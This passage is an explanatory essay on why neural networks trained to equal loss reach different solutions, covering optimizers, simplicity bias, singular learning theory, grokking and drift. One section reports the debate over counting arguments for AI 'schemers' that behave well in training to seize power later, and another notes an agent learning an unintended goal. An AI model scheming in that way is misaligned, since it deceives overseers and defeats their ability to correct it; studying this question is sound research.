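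ReLU networks are even harder to analyze, because each neuron learns only from the examples on which it is active. Gal Vardi and Ohad Shamir showed in 2021 that even for a single ReLU neuron, no general rule of the "smallest norm" kind describes which solution training reaches. Their counterexample uses only three examples with three features each. But when all the inputs are perpendicular to one another, training from small initial weights does find the smallest-norm solution.

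Lai and colleagues studied random data between these extremes, in networks with one or two ReLU neurons. They found that training ends close to the smallest-norm solution but generally not at it. With n examples and d independent inputs of equal variance, the gap is proportional to √(n/d). This result requires the strong assumptions that d exceeds a large multiple of n², the starting weights are small, and every neuron starts out active on every example. With random starting weights, a neuron can remain inactive on an example it needs to fit, and training can end at a poor solution. Training also changes only the weights into the neurons.

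### The choice of optimizer

The rule that turns a gradient into a step, known as the optimizer, matters as much as the coordinates. These three rules all start from (0, 0) in the original two-weight model and take small steps:

| Rule | Ends at | What is smallest there, among all zero-loss solutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | Sum of squared weights |
| Change only the weight with the largest gradient entry | (2.5, 0) | Sum of absolute weights |
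| Change both weights equally, using only the signs | (1.67, 1.67) | Largest absolute weight |

The second rule reaches B without any change of coordinates. Similar differences occur in classification. Soudry and colleagues note that changing one weight at a time leads to a maximum margin under a different measure of distance, and that Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight separately, also changes the result.

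Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that researchers have judged optimizers too much by speed and too little by the kind of solution they find. In one experiment, they trained small networks on three versions of a handwritten-digit task in succession, each with the pixels scrambled in a different order. They compared SGD, AdamW (a variant of Adam) and Shampoo, which also takes into account how changing one weight affects the gradients of others. For each of ten seeds, all three optimizers started from the same weights. The networks trained with Shampoo remembered the earlier tasks best, and their hidden activity occupied fewer dimensions.

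The starting weights were identical, so they can't explain the difference. However, Pascanu and colleagues tuned each optimizer's settings separately and stopped training according to test error, so the training losses may have differed, and the experiment is not a strict comparison of solutions with equal loss. They also describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a proposed method.

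Their second example shows that parameterization and optimizer are partly interchangeable. An existing method, Power-propagation, replaces each weight with a power of a trained number, which keeps small weights small and produces sparse networks. Pascanu and colleagues argue that keeping the original weights and making each weight's step proportional to a power of its size has the same effect. Similarly, under gradient flow, the difference-of-squares parameterization is equivalent to training w1 and w2 directly, each with its own learning rate proportional to √(w² + 4α⁴).

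This equivalence also means that the effect of a parameterization depends on the optimizer, so an explanation based on the parameterization has to mention the optimizer too. For example, Power-propagation works much less well with Adam, because Adam's rescaling largely cancels the difference in step sizes between small and large weights.

### How far the theorems reach

Most of these theorems concern linear models, or networks that are linear in their inputs and have unusually simple connections. Lyu and Li's theorem covers deep nonlinear networks, but its conclusion is weaker. The other nonlinear results concern networks with a single layer of ReLU or squaring neurons. Networks used in practice have many layers, and their training usually involves momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next), adaptive step sizes and normalization of the activity inside the network. Zhao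 lists several of these among the things that can change the path of training. Many of the theorems also assume that training reaches a perfect fit, and identify which one.

Some of the assumptions fail for ordinary data. The result of Lai and colleagues requires each example to contain far more numbers than there are training examples, whereas CIFAR-10 has many more training images than numbers in each image. The classification theorem for linear models requires data that a linear rule can separate, and actual training runs may end long before they get near the limit it describes.

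The theorems show that changing the starting weights, coordinates or optimizer can change the solution even when the data and the loss stay the same. For larger networks, the evidence is experimental. In the parentheses task, for example, the starting weights had a large effect. None of these theorems would predict, from a transformer's starting weights, how it will treat the badly nested strings.

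## Simplicity bias and the share of weight settings that compute each function

One can ask what share of weight settings compute each function, without following the path of training. If nearly all the settings that fit the data compute the same function, most methods of searching for a fit should find that function.

Suppose the two-weight model answers "yes" when w1x1 + w2x2 is positive and "no" otherwise, and we draw both weights at random from the same bell curve centered on zero. Among the draws that answer "yes" on the training input (2, 1), about 65 percent also answer "yes" on the new input (0, 1), and the other 35 percent answer "no". Both answers on the new input fit the training example, but more weight settings give "yes".

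### Counting functions in a small network

The parameter-function map assigns to each weight setting the function it computes. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied this map in a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two layers of 40 ReLUs and one yes-or-no output. The network has 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions (about 3 × 10³⁸), and it can compute almost all of them. They sampled up to 10 billion random weight settings, without any training, and counted how often each function appeared.

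Some functions came up many times in the 10 billion draws. If all functions had equal shares, almost certainly none would have come up twice. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one made up about 1.1 percent of all draws. By extending this curve to all 2¹²⁸ functions, Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated that the shares span 39 orders of magnitude, although the sample could show only about ten.

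The common functions were all simple. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, explain this kind of bias with monkeys at typewriters. A monkey typing at random on a keyboard with M keys produces a particular string of 1,000 digits with probability 1/M¹⁰⁰⁰. But if a computer runs whatever the monkey types, the 21-character program `print "01" 500 times;` produces the 1,000-digit string 0101…, and the monkey types that program with probability 1/M²¹. A network's weights are a little like the typed program. A simple function puts fewer constraints on the weights, so more settings compute it.

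The mathematical version is an upper bound. If K(f) is the complexity of function f, then

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where a and b depend on the network but not on f. The bound prevents complex functions from being common. It doesn't prove that a network is biased at all, and it allows some simple functions to be rare.

### Measures of simplicity

Ideally K would be the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the function's outputs, but no algorithm can compute this in general. Valle Pérez and colleagues mainly used Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from file compression. They wrote each function as a string of its 128 outputs and cut the string into "words", with a new word starting whenever the text stops being a copy of something earlier. For a string of length n,

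K = log₂(n) × (words reading forwards + words reading backwards) / 2

except that a string of all zeros or all ones gets just log₂(n), which is 7 here. The string 0101… has three words in either direction (the first two digits, and then a long copy), so its complexity is 21. One of the functions that they trained networks to learn had a complexity of 84.

They also tried other measures:

- *Entropy* depends only on the proportions of zeros and ones. It is 0 if all the outputs are the same and 1 if they are evenly split.
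- *Boolean complexity* is the number of logical operations in a short formula for the function.
- The *critical sample ratio* is the fraction of inputs at which changing a single input can change the output.

These measures can rank two functions in opposite orders. With the input combinations listed in numerical order, 0101… is the function that copies the last input. It needs no logical operations, but its entropy is 1, and its critical sample ratio is also 1 because flipping the last input always changes the output. The function that answers "yes" only if all seven inputs are "yes" needs six operations, but its entropy is about 0.07 and its critical sample ratio about 0.06. Copying is therefore simpler by Boolean complexity but far more complex by the other two measures.

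All the complexity measures correlated with how often random weights produced a function, so the general bias toward simple functions doesn't depend on which measure is used. But the choice of measure might affect an explanation of why training selected one function over another. Entropy seems to be the weakest measure, since among target functions with an entropy of 1, networks still made more errors on those with higher Lempel-Ziv complexity. Lempel-Ziv complexity is also imperfect, because it treats the digits of π as random even though a short program can compute them.

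The number of weights is a worse guide than any of these. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), the network that generalized best had about 10,000 times as many weights as the smallest one that could fit the data.

### Does SGD follow the shares?

In the original two-weight model, gradient descent selects solutions exactly in proportion to their share of weight settings. If both weights are drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the draws that land almost on the zero-loss line are spread along it around A, also with standard deviation 1. Gradient descent from random starts with the same distribution moves each start to the nearest point on the line, which gives exactly the same spread. Either way, the weights end up near A about 1.9 times as often as near B, and about 22,000 times as often as near C. This agreement depends on the optimizer, since the rule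 that changes both weights equally would spread its endpoints around (5/3, 5/3) instead.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues made the comparison for larger networks in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained a network with two layers of 1,024 ReLUs a million times to tell odd from even handwritten digits. Each run used the same 10,000 training images and stopped when the network classified them all correctly. They counted two networks as computing the same function if both gave the same labels to 100 test images, which leaves about 10³⁰ possible functions. Randomly drawn weights would practically never fit all 10,000 training images, so they used a Gaussian process, a statistical model equivalent to an infinitely wide network with random weights, to estimate what such draws would give.

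The two methods agreed closely. They had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7 percent of the SGD runs and 99.96 percent of the simulated random draws. A few tens of functions made up 90 percent of the outcomes under both methods. The average test error was 1.88 percent for SGD and 1.61 percent for random sampling. Results were similar with several other optimizers and on images of clothing and film reviews, although changing the optimizer or batch size had small effects.

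This is strong evidence about these networks, but the test was coarser than the number 10³⁰ makes it seem. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent of each other. When a network gets 98 of 100 images right, its "function" is mostly a list of the few hard images it got wrong, so the agreement may largely mean that both methods tend to get the same images wrong. They also deliberately used wide networks to stay close to the Gaussian process.

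### Weakening the bias on purpose

Correlations like these can't rule out that some other property of the networks is responsible for their good predictions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) therefore changed the strength of the simplicity bias in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*. They used networks whose neurons apply tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of a ReLU. Drawing the weights from a wider distribution makes complex functions more common in tanh networks but makes little difference in ReLU networks.

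Tanh networks with either a strong or a weak bias toward simple functions were trained on 64 of the 128 inputs of a seven-input Boolean function and tested on the other 64. There are 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training half perfectly, and picking one of them at random does no better than guessing on the test half. The strongly biased networks did much better than guessing when the target function was simple. The weakly biased networks did significantly worse than the strongly biased ones on simple targets, and both kinds did badly on very complex targets.

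Even in the weakly biased networks, each of the simplest functions was about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. This bias was still too small to offset the much greater number of complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If each function's share of weight settings falls as 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel and all levels of complexity are about equally likely, which is close to what random draws gave in the strongly biased network. If the share falls only as 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 100 are together 32 times as likely as functions of complexity 50.

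A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random examples with probability about (1 − ε)ᵐ. Multiplying this by the share of functions at each level of complexity gave a good prediction of how complex the trained networks' functions would be. Test error rose on standard image datasets too when the weights came from a wider distribution.

However, SGD's starting weights also came from the wider distribution, so the experiment changed two things at once. Starting weights can affect the solution in ways that don't involve the shares. For example, their scale can determine whether the network undergoes lazy training or feature learning. The paper also allows that SGD adds useful biases of its own, and that these probably matter a good deal for large models such as GPT-4.

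### The arrival of the frequent

In evolution, genotypes (an organism's genes) map to phenotypes (its physical traits) much as weight settings map to functions. Many genotypes lead to the same phenotype, and some phenotypes have far more genotypes than others. Random mutation therefore produces some phenotypes much more often than others, even before natural selection acts on them.

*The Arrival of the Frequent* (Schaper and Louis, 2014) showed by simulation that a difference in the number of genotypes that produce a trait can outweigh a difference in fitness. The simulations used RNA, a molecule whose sequence of letters, its genotype, determines how it folds. Each population started with one folded shape and could reach two fitter shapes. Fewer genotypes produced the fitter of the two. The more frequent shape appeared earlier and more often, and usually took over the population even when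 the rare shape was much fitter. In general, the time a population took to discover a shape was roughly inversely proportional to the shape's frequency.

Johnston and colleagues simulated the evolution of shapes that assemble themselves from square blocks, and gave every shape made of 16 blocks the same maximum fitness. Of the 13,079,255 such shapes, only 17 look the same after a quarter turn, but these 17 made up about 30 percent of the outcomes. Selection explains why the populations ended with 16 blocks, but since all 16-block shapes were equally fit, it can't explain why they ended with symmetric ones so often.

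The pattern also appears in nature. Johnston and colleagues found that natural protein complexes are far more symmetric than possible complexes in general. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* reports that RNA structures occur in organisms about as often as they do among randomly chosen sequences, even though random choice ignores natural selection. This doesn't rule out a role for selection, since natural RNA has to function.

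Johnston and colleagues cite the results on SGD as support for their view of evolution. But a phenotype with more genotypes appears sooner because mutations arise at random. Whether gradient descent moves towards a function with a large share of weight settings depends on the slope of the loss.

### Guessing until something fits

The most direct way to test whether the optimizer matters is to fit the training data without one. "Guess and check" does this by drawing random weight settings until one fits. It works only for very small tasks, because if a random network has an even chance of getting each label right, fitting 30 labels takes about a billion draws.

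In 2023, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues tried this and found that networks obtained by guessing predicted new data about as well as networks trained by gradient descent, and that wider networks did better. Their results supported the *volume hypothesis*, the view that most of the weight settings that fit the data generalize well. Wilson shares this view.

Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein objected that confounding factors in the experimental procedure affected the comparison. In their own experiments, guessing did worse than gradient descent, especially in wide networks, and extra width improved only gradient descent. Extra depth made both methods worse, but they were cautious about this result, which conflicts with much other evidence that depth helps.

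Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, tried to settle the matter by proof in a simpler setting. The task is to recover a matrix from incomplete measurements, when the true matrix has low rank. The learner writes its answer as a product of weight matrices, with or without a nonlinear function between them. They proved two theorems:

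- *Width.* As the weight matrices get wider, guess and check becomes no better than drawing one random weight setting and ignoring the data. Gradient descent provably does well in at least one such case, with two layers and no nonlinear function.
- *Depth.* As the number of matrices grows, guess and check becomes nearly perfect, provided the true matrix has rank one and there is no nonlinear function.

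The matrix from the earlier example, with rows (1, 2) and (2, ?), shows why. In a very wide random product, the entries are almost independent, so keeping only the draws that match the three known entries leaves the fourth as random as before. But a product of many random matrices is almost always close to rank one, so the missing entry is close to 4.

These theorems show that the optimizer matters in some cases, so the volume hypothesis can't hold for all networks. They don't contradict the results on handwritten digits, even though those networks were wide. Each column of the matrix acts like the output for a separate input, so one column gives little information about another. But images overlap, and a wide random network tends to give similar images similar outputs. The width theorem also excludes ReLUs, and it fixes in advance how closely a guess has to fit the data, so guessing might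 do better under a stricter requirement. Experiments with 5 × 5 matrices agreed with both theorems, including for one variant of the ReLU that the proofs don't cover.

### Counting arguments about AI goals

The same issue arises in a dispute about whether advanced AI systems will be schemers, which are AIs that behave well during training because they expect this to help them gain power later. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses a "counting argument" for expecting schemers. According to this argument, an AI that does well in training because it wants what its trainers reward must have a fairly specific goal. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because doing well in training helps protect that goal from being changed. Many more goals are therefore compatible with scheming, and all of them lead to equally good behavior in training.

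Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version of the argument, which doesn't assume that training is equally likely to produce each goal. In this version, if a great many goals would lead an AI to scheme, and nobody knows how training selects between them and the others, it would be rash to give scheming a very low probability.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize. Far more functions fit the training data but fail on new data than fit both, so counting would lead us to expect every network to fail. Since trained networks often succeed, something is wrong with counting each possibility equally. The result of a count also depends on how one divides up the possibilities, and Belrose and Pope saw no justification for treating goals as a list from which training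 picks one.

Evan Hubinger replied that a proper counting argument would count weight settings, not functions as Belrose and Pope had done. He argued that this count favors simple functions and would correctly predict that networks generalize, but might still favor schemers.

The experiments on small networks support Belrose and Pope against the argument that counts every function equally. With 2⁶⁴ functions fitting the data, that argument predicts that networks will do no better than guessing on unseen inputs, and the strongly biased networks did far better. But Belrose and Pope's reply doesn't show that schemers are unlikely. The likelihood of a schemer depends on the number of scheming goals multiplied by their average share of weight settings. In the small networks, complex functions were more numerous but had smaller shares, and the two effects roughly canceled out, so the number of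 functions alone was a poor guide to what training would produce. Nobody has measured the corresponding shares for the goals of an advanced AI.

Both sides therefore need a measure, meaning a rule for how much each possibility counts, and a reason to think that training follows it. Plain volume won't do. As *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* points out, sets of solutions generally extend to infinity, so their volumes can't be compared directly. One remedy is to weight each setting by how likely it is as a starting point. (Another is to measure how volume shrinks close to a solution, as the learning coefficient does.)

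The choice of weight distribution can greatly change the answer. In the two-weight model, the neighborhood of A is about 22,000 times as likely as that of C when weights are drawn with standard deviation 1, but only 1.1 times as likely with standard deviation 10. The distribution of starting weights is a reasonable choice because training draws from it, but it predicts the outcome only if the optimizer preserves the shares. Gradient descent does so in the two-weight model but not in very wide matrix products.

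## Singular learning theory: preferring the more degenerate solution

One can also compare solutions by how quickly the volume of weight settings around each one shrinks as the tolerance on the loss gets tighter. The statistician Sumio Watanabe built singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian learning, on this rate. It predicts that, among equally good solutions, a Bayesian learner increasingly favors the more degenerate ones as it sees more data.

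### The learning coefficient

If a model has a single weight w and its loss is w², the weights with a loss of at most ε form an interval of length 2ε^(1/2). If the loss is w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4). As ε falls from 0.0001 to 0.00000001, the first interval shrinks from 0.02 to 0.0002 and the second from 0.2 to 0.02. The second shrinks more slowly because w⁴ is flatter around its minimum.

For any number of weights, let V(ε) be the volume of the settings near a solution whose loss exceeds the solution's by at most ε. As ε goes to zero,

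V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln(1/ε))^(m−1)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and a lower λ means a more degenerate solution. Wang and Murfet describe it as the number of bits needed to specify weights that halve the remaining excess loss. The whole number m, the multiplicity, exceeds 1 only at special points. Levine gives the example a²b², which is zero along both axes. Where the axes cross, λ is 1/2 and m is 2.

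In simple cases, the coefficient λ is a sum over directions. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) explain in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that a direction adds 1/2 if the loss rises as the square of the distance moved along it, 1/4 if the loss rises as the fourth power, and nothing if the loss doesn't change. If the data determine all d weights, λ is therefore d/2.

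Unused parts of a network lower the coefficient. For example, a ReLU neuron with ten incoming weights and one outgoing weight can add as much as 5 to the coefficient if the network uses it. Subtracting one of its 11 weights for the freedom to rescale leaves 10, and half of that is 5. If the outgoing weight is zero, the incoming weights can take any values without changing the network's output, and the neuron adds at most 1/2.

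### The free-energy formula

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every weight setting instead of choosing one. It starts with a prior probability for each setting and multiplies it by the probability that setting gives the training data. Normalizing the results gives the posterior. If the loss L is the average negative log-probability of the n training examples, the multiplier is e^(−nL).

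The free energy F of a region of weight settings is minus the logarithm of the region's total after this multiplication, so a region with lower free energy has more posterior probability. Watanabe proved that for a neighborhood of a solution w*,

F = nL(w*) + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a bounded remainder

The terms have these meanings:

- nL(w*) is the total loss of the solution on the training data.
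- λ ln n is the cost of a shrinking volume. With n examples, the data rule out weights whose excess loss is much above 1/n. The remaining volume is about n^(−λ), and minus the logarithm of that is λ ln n.
- (m − 1) ln ln n is a small correction for multiplicity.
- The remainder depends on the prior and on the constant c, and it doesn't grow with n.

When two solutions have the same loss, the difference in λ ln n eventually determines which one the learner favors. The coefficient λ also determines the learner's expected error on new data from the same source, which is about λ/n if the model can represent that source exactly.

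### Two minima with zero loss

The loss K(w) = w²(w − 1)⁴ is zero at w = 0 and at w = 1. Near 0 it behaves like w², so the coefficient there is 1/2. Near 1 it behaves like (w − 1)⁴, so the coefficient is 1/4. The posterior odds in favor of the second minimum therefore grow like

n^(1/2 − 1/4) = n^(1/4)

At n = 10,000 this is a factor of 10. (With a uniform prior, the bounded remainder changes the figure by only a few percent.)

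A tiny difference in loss can cancel this advantage. If the second minimum had a loss of 0.00023, its total loss over 10,000 examples would be 2.3, which is about the natural logarithm of 10. The two minima would then be about equally probable.

Since the loss term grows like n and the volume term only like ln n, the posterior always favors the better fit once n is large enough. If the second minimum has a loss of 0.0001, the posterior favors it up to about 25,000 examples and favors the first after that. At 100,000 examples, the odds against the second are more than 1,000 to 1. The coefficient matters only for solutions whose losses differ by no more than about (ln n)/n.

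### Solutions with the same coefficient

In many of the choices discussed in earlier sections, the solutions have the same coefficient. On the curve ab = 1, with loss ½(ab − 1)², the loss rises as the square of the distance from the curve and doesn't change along it, so the coefficient is 1/2 at every point. The strip of near-solutions is about 1.5 times as wide at (1, 1) as at (2, 0.5), but this affects only the bounded remainder, so more data don't strengthen the preference for the wider part.

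A, B and C in the two-weight model also all have a coefficient of 1/2. If we write each weight as a difference of two squares, every zero-loss setting of the four trained numbers still has a coefficient of 1/2. Yet in those coordinates, lowering the starting value α from 10 to 0.01 moved the end of training from A almost to B. Degeneracy can't explain this change, because all the zero-loss solutions are equally degenerate.

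### Estimating the coefficient

Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, notes that mathematicians have found exact local learning coefficients only for special cases, such as deep linear networks. Kurumadani derives upper bounds for a wider class of networks with one hidden layer. In some cases the bound is higher than the true value.

For larger networks, researchers estimate the coefficient by disturbing the trained weights and recording how much the loss rises. The sampler takes gradient steps with added random noise, and a pull toward the trained weights w* keeps it from wandering off to another solution. The estimate is

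λ ≈ nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w*)

where β, often 1/ln n, makes the sampler less sensitive to the loss. The one-weight examples show why this works. Without the pull, the sampler visits w with probability proportional to e^(−nβ × loss). For the loss w² the average loss is then 1/(2nβ), which gives an estimate of 1/2, and for w⁴ it is 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4.

The method is less reliable in large networks. When Ji and colleagues applied it with the usual settings to Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, the sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the trained model. When the pull was strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the pull. Ji and colleagues therefore restricted the samples to a region where the predictions stay the same.

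### Steering the choice between two rules

Wang and Murfet used the theory to control which rule a network learns in the parentheses task. The coefficient depends on the training data, so changing the mix of strings might raise it more for one rule than the other, even though the equal-count rule and the nested rule both still fit perfectly.

They proceeded as follows:

1. They took 30 of the networks that Li and colleagues had trained and estimated, for each of 1,024 training strings, how giving that string more weight would change each network's coefficient.
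2. They compared the three networks that followed the nested rule most closely with the three that followed the equal-count rule most closely, and looked for strings with very different effects on the two groups.
3. They generated thousands of similar strings and put them in place of some of the "false" strings in the training data.
4. They trained 100 new networks on each mix.

Two kinds of string stood out, and both rules reject all of them. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, such as `(())))`. "Almost equal" strings have two more parentheses of one kind than of the other, and they tend to close more than they have opened, as in `)())`.

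A network that follows the nested rule scores 1 on the strings that Li and colleagues excluded from training, and a network that follows the equal-count rule scores 0 on them.

| Training mix | Intended change in the coefficient | Measured change | Mean accuracy on excluded strings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested strings | Up for the nested rule | Up for nested, hardly any for equal count | 0.004 |
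| More almost-equal strings | Up for the equal-count rule | Down for both, most for nested | 0.497 |

With the almost-nested strings, all 100 networks learned the equal-count rule. The almost-equal strings moved the average toward the nested rule, but Wang and Murfet acknowledge that this happened "through a different mechanism than intended". They had meant to make the equal-count solution less degenerate but instead made the nested solution more degenerate. They suggest that their method may have failed because it assumes very small changes to the data, and the actual changes were large.

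This is strong evidence that the training data can affect which of two rules a network learns even when both fit the data equally well. It is weaker evidence that the coefficient explains the choice, because the new strings also changed the gradients throughout training, including early on, when the networks followed neither rule. An almost-nested string looks correct until its last two symbols, so it may be harder for a network learning to check nesting than for one learning to count. In that case, ordinary gradient descent would favor counting whether or not it behaves like a Bayesian learner. The experiment had no comparison group trained on strings chosen for some other reason, which might have helped separate the two explanations.

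Wang and Murfet also steered a small language model by changing how heavily the loss weighted words that continue a sequence seen earlier in the text. Giving these words no weight almost entirely prevented the model from forming induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and help to copy what followed it. Giving them four times the usual weight made the heads form sooner. Loss is enough to explain these results, because the change in weight removed or increased the benefit of having the heads.

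### Grokking as a change of solution

Some networks fit their training data early but do badly on new data for a long time, then suddenly improve. This is called grokking. The training loss is already low before the improvement, so a further fall in loss seems a poor explanation for it.

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) interpret grokking as a move from one basin, or region of low loss, to another. Solutions in the first basin memorize the training examples, while those in the second generalize and have a lower learning coefficient. The researchers trained networks with one layer of squaring neurons to add numbers modulo 53 (keeping only the remainder after division by 53). Averaged over 100 seeds, the coefficient estimated from the training data alone rose to a peak and then fell, while accuracy on new examples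 climbed and training accuracy hardly changed.

Total curvature followed nearly the same course as the coefficient during the transition. Afterward, the coefficient kept falling while total curvature began to rise. A solution can therefore become more degenerate overall while getting steeper in the directions that affect the loss.

The measured curves fit the interpretation better than the formulas do. For this experiment's networks, with 1,024 hidden neurons, the formula for a typical generalizing solution gives a coefficient of about 81,000 and the formula for memorizing solutions gives at most about 27,000, the reverse of the order the interpretation requires. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the memorizing formula treats the hidden weights as frozen, and Cullen and colleagues warn that trained networks may have lower coefficients than the generalizing formula gives.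 But the claim that the generalizing basin has the lower coefficient rests on the measured estimates.

The training also included slight weight decay, which keeps changing the weights after the loss is nearly zero and might have caused the move on its own. Cullen and colleagues distinguish which basin a Bayesian learner prefers from when SGD moves, and they use theory to answer only the first question. Watanabe's formula applies as the number of examples grows, but grokking happens as training continues on a fixed set of examples.

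### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

The same gap affects every use of the theory to explain training. It can be large, as with the loss w²(w − 1)⁴, which has minima at 0 and 1 and a peak between them at w = 1/3. Gradient descent with small steps goes to 0 from any start below 1/3 and to 1 from any start above it. If the starts are spread evenly between −1 and 2, the odds in favor of the more degenerate minimum, at 1, are 5 to 4 for any n. A Bayesian learner whose prior is uniform over the same range gives odds of about 10 to 1 at n = 10,000.

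Noise doesn't necessarily close this gap. Gradient descent with the right kind of added noise samples from the posterior if it runs long enough. But the peak has a loss of about 0.022, so at n = 10,000 the posterior density there is about e^220 times lower than at either minimum. A run that starts near 0 would practically never cross the peak.

Training is more likely to reach the more degenerate solutions when the solutions form a connected set, because a run can then move between them without increasing the loss. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studied gradient descent with equal noise in all directions. In one example, the loss is x⁴y², which is zero on both axes. Away from the origin, the learning coefficient is 1/2 on the x-axis and 1/4 on the y-axis, so the y-axis is the more degenerate set. A run that starts on the x-axis is pulled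 toward the origin on average, more strongly as it gets closer, and it stays on the y-axis once it reaches it.

Larsson derives a similar candidate for the limiting behavior under a large class of losses, but doesn't prove that actual runs converge to it. The results also require a loss function without kinks, which excludes ReLU networks, and noise that is equal in all directions, which SGD's noise usually isn't. Larsson studies small learning rates on a fixed dataset, and connecting this to Watanabe's results on growing datasets remains a separate problem.

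Wang and Murfet call the idea that SGD finds the solutions a posterior favors "a hypothesis rather than a theorem". They support it with the experiments on handwritten digits, where SGD and random sampling mostly gave the same functions. Other researchers make a weaker assumption. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighborhood of the weights that training reached as a "local Bayesian model". This is enough to measure how degenerate a trained network is, but it doesn't explain why training ended in that neighborhood.

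### Opposing staircases

Levine proposes closing the gap first in deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in turn. Starting from small weights, these networks learn the strongest pattern in the data, then the next strongest, and so on. The loss falls in steps, with plateaus near saddle points, where the slope is zero but some directions still lead downhill. According to *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026), a two-layer network with starting weights of size ρ stays near each saddle for a time of order ln(1/ρ), then moves to the next in a time of order one.

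Levine's problem, "Opposing staircases", is to determine whether some version of the learning coefficient rises as the loss falls, so that the network becomes less degenerate with each pattern it learns. The usual definition doesn't work at a saddle because some nearby weights have a lower loss, so the volume V(ε) doesn't shrink to zero. Solving the problem therefore requires finding a suitable definition, calculating its value at each saddle, and proving or refuting that the values rise.

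Levine mentions one possible definition, which counts the nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below. In the network with weights a and b and loss ½(ab − 1)², the saddle is at (0, 0), and the condition there is roughly |ab| ≤ ε. The area of this region shrinks like ε ln(1/ε), so the exponent is 1. At the solutions, where ab = 1, the exponent is 1/2. With this definition, the second staircase goes down instead of up, at least in this tiny network.

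As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published a solution to the full problem. Solving it would link the path of gradient descent to the Bayesian theory in one family of networks. It would not by itself explain why training selects one solution over another with equal loss, since each step of the staircase has a different loss.

### Degenerate, intended and readable solutions

Even if training did prefer low coefficients, it might not select the solution its designers wanted. The coefficient depends on the loss over the training data, so it does not indicate which rule people intended for other inputs. The formula λ/n also applies only to new data from the same source. In the parentheses task, Wang and Murfet's method for changing the coefficients made every network learn the equal-count rule, which fails on the excluded strings.

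The preference can hold even when the more degenerate solution is slightly worse, as in the case where a loss of 0.0001 didn't matter until about 25,000 examples. Wang and Murfet suggest that something similar could happen with agents trained by reward. If the cheese in a maze is usually in the corner, training may select "go to the corner" over "go to the cheese" because it is simpler, even though it earns slightly less reward.

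A low coefficient doesn't guarantee a readable mechanism either. Braun and colleagues shaped the hidden activity of two-layer linear networks into an elephant. In these networks, replacing W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the loss unchanged and scales volumes in weight space by a constant factor, which doesn't change the coefficient λ. The elephant solution therefore has the same coefficient as an orderly solution related to it by this replacement.

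Nonlinear networks allow fewer such changes, so the two kinds of simplicity might be more closely linked there. Levine poses this as another open problem, for networks of squaring neurons that add numbers modulo an odd number p. Some perfect solutions have a readable form in which each active neuron uses waves of a single frequency. Levine asks whether, in a region around one of these, every perfect solution with the lowest coefficient has this form. The smallest nontrivial case has p = 5 and nine hidden neurons.

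## Drift among equally good solutions

Gould and Lewontin's list of alternatives to adaptation begins with genetic drift, the spread of a variant by chance alone. Solutions with zero loss are equally good by training's only standard, so chance might also move a network among them. Noise in the labels or weight updates does cause such movement, but the movement usually has a direction.

### The neutral theory

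In *Evolutionary Rate at the Molecular Level* (1968), the geneticist Kimura used differences between the proteins of living species to estimate how fast mammalian DNA changes. He estimated about one substitution every two years across the whole genome. (A substitution is the replacement of one variant by another throughout a population.) J. B. S. Haldane had put the usual rate at about one per 300 generations. Selection replaces a variant by making its carriers die early or leave fewer offspring, and Kimura calculated that no mammal species could withstand the losses needed for selection to work at the faster rate. He concluded that most of these mutations must be neutral or nearly neutral.

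The theory's central result concerns a population of N individuals with two copies of each gene, where each copy acquires a new neutral mutation with probability μ per generation.

1. The population has 2N copies, so 2Nμ new neutral mutations appear in each generation.
2. Eventually all copies of the gene will descend from just one of today's copies. No copy has an advantage, so a new mutation has a probability of 1/(2N) of being on that one.
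3. The rate of substitution is therefore 2Nμ × 1/(2N) = μ.

Population size cancels out. If μ is 1 in 100,000, a population of 1,000 gets a new neutral mutation about every 50 generations, and one in 2,000 of these spreads to everyone. A population of a million gets 20 in every generation, but only one in two million spreads, so both populations average one substitution per 100,000 generations.

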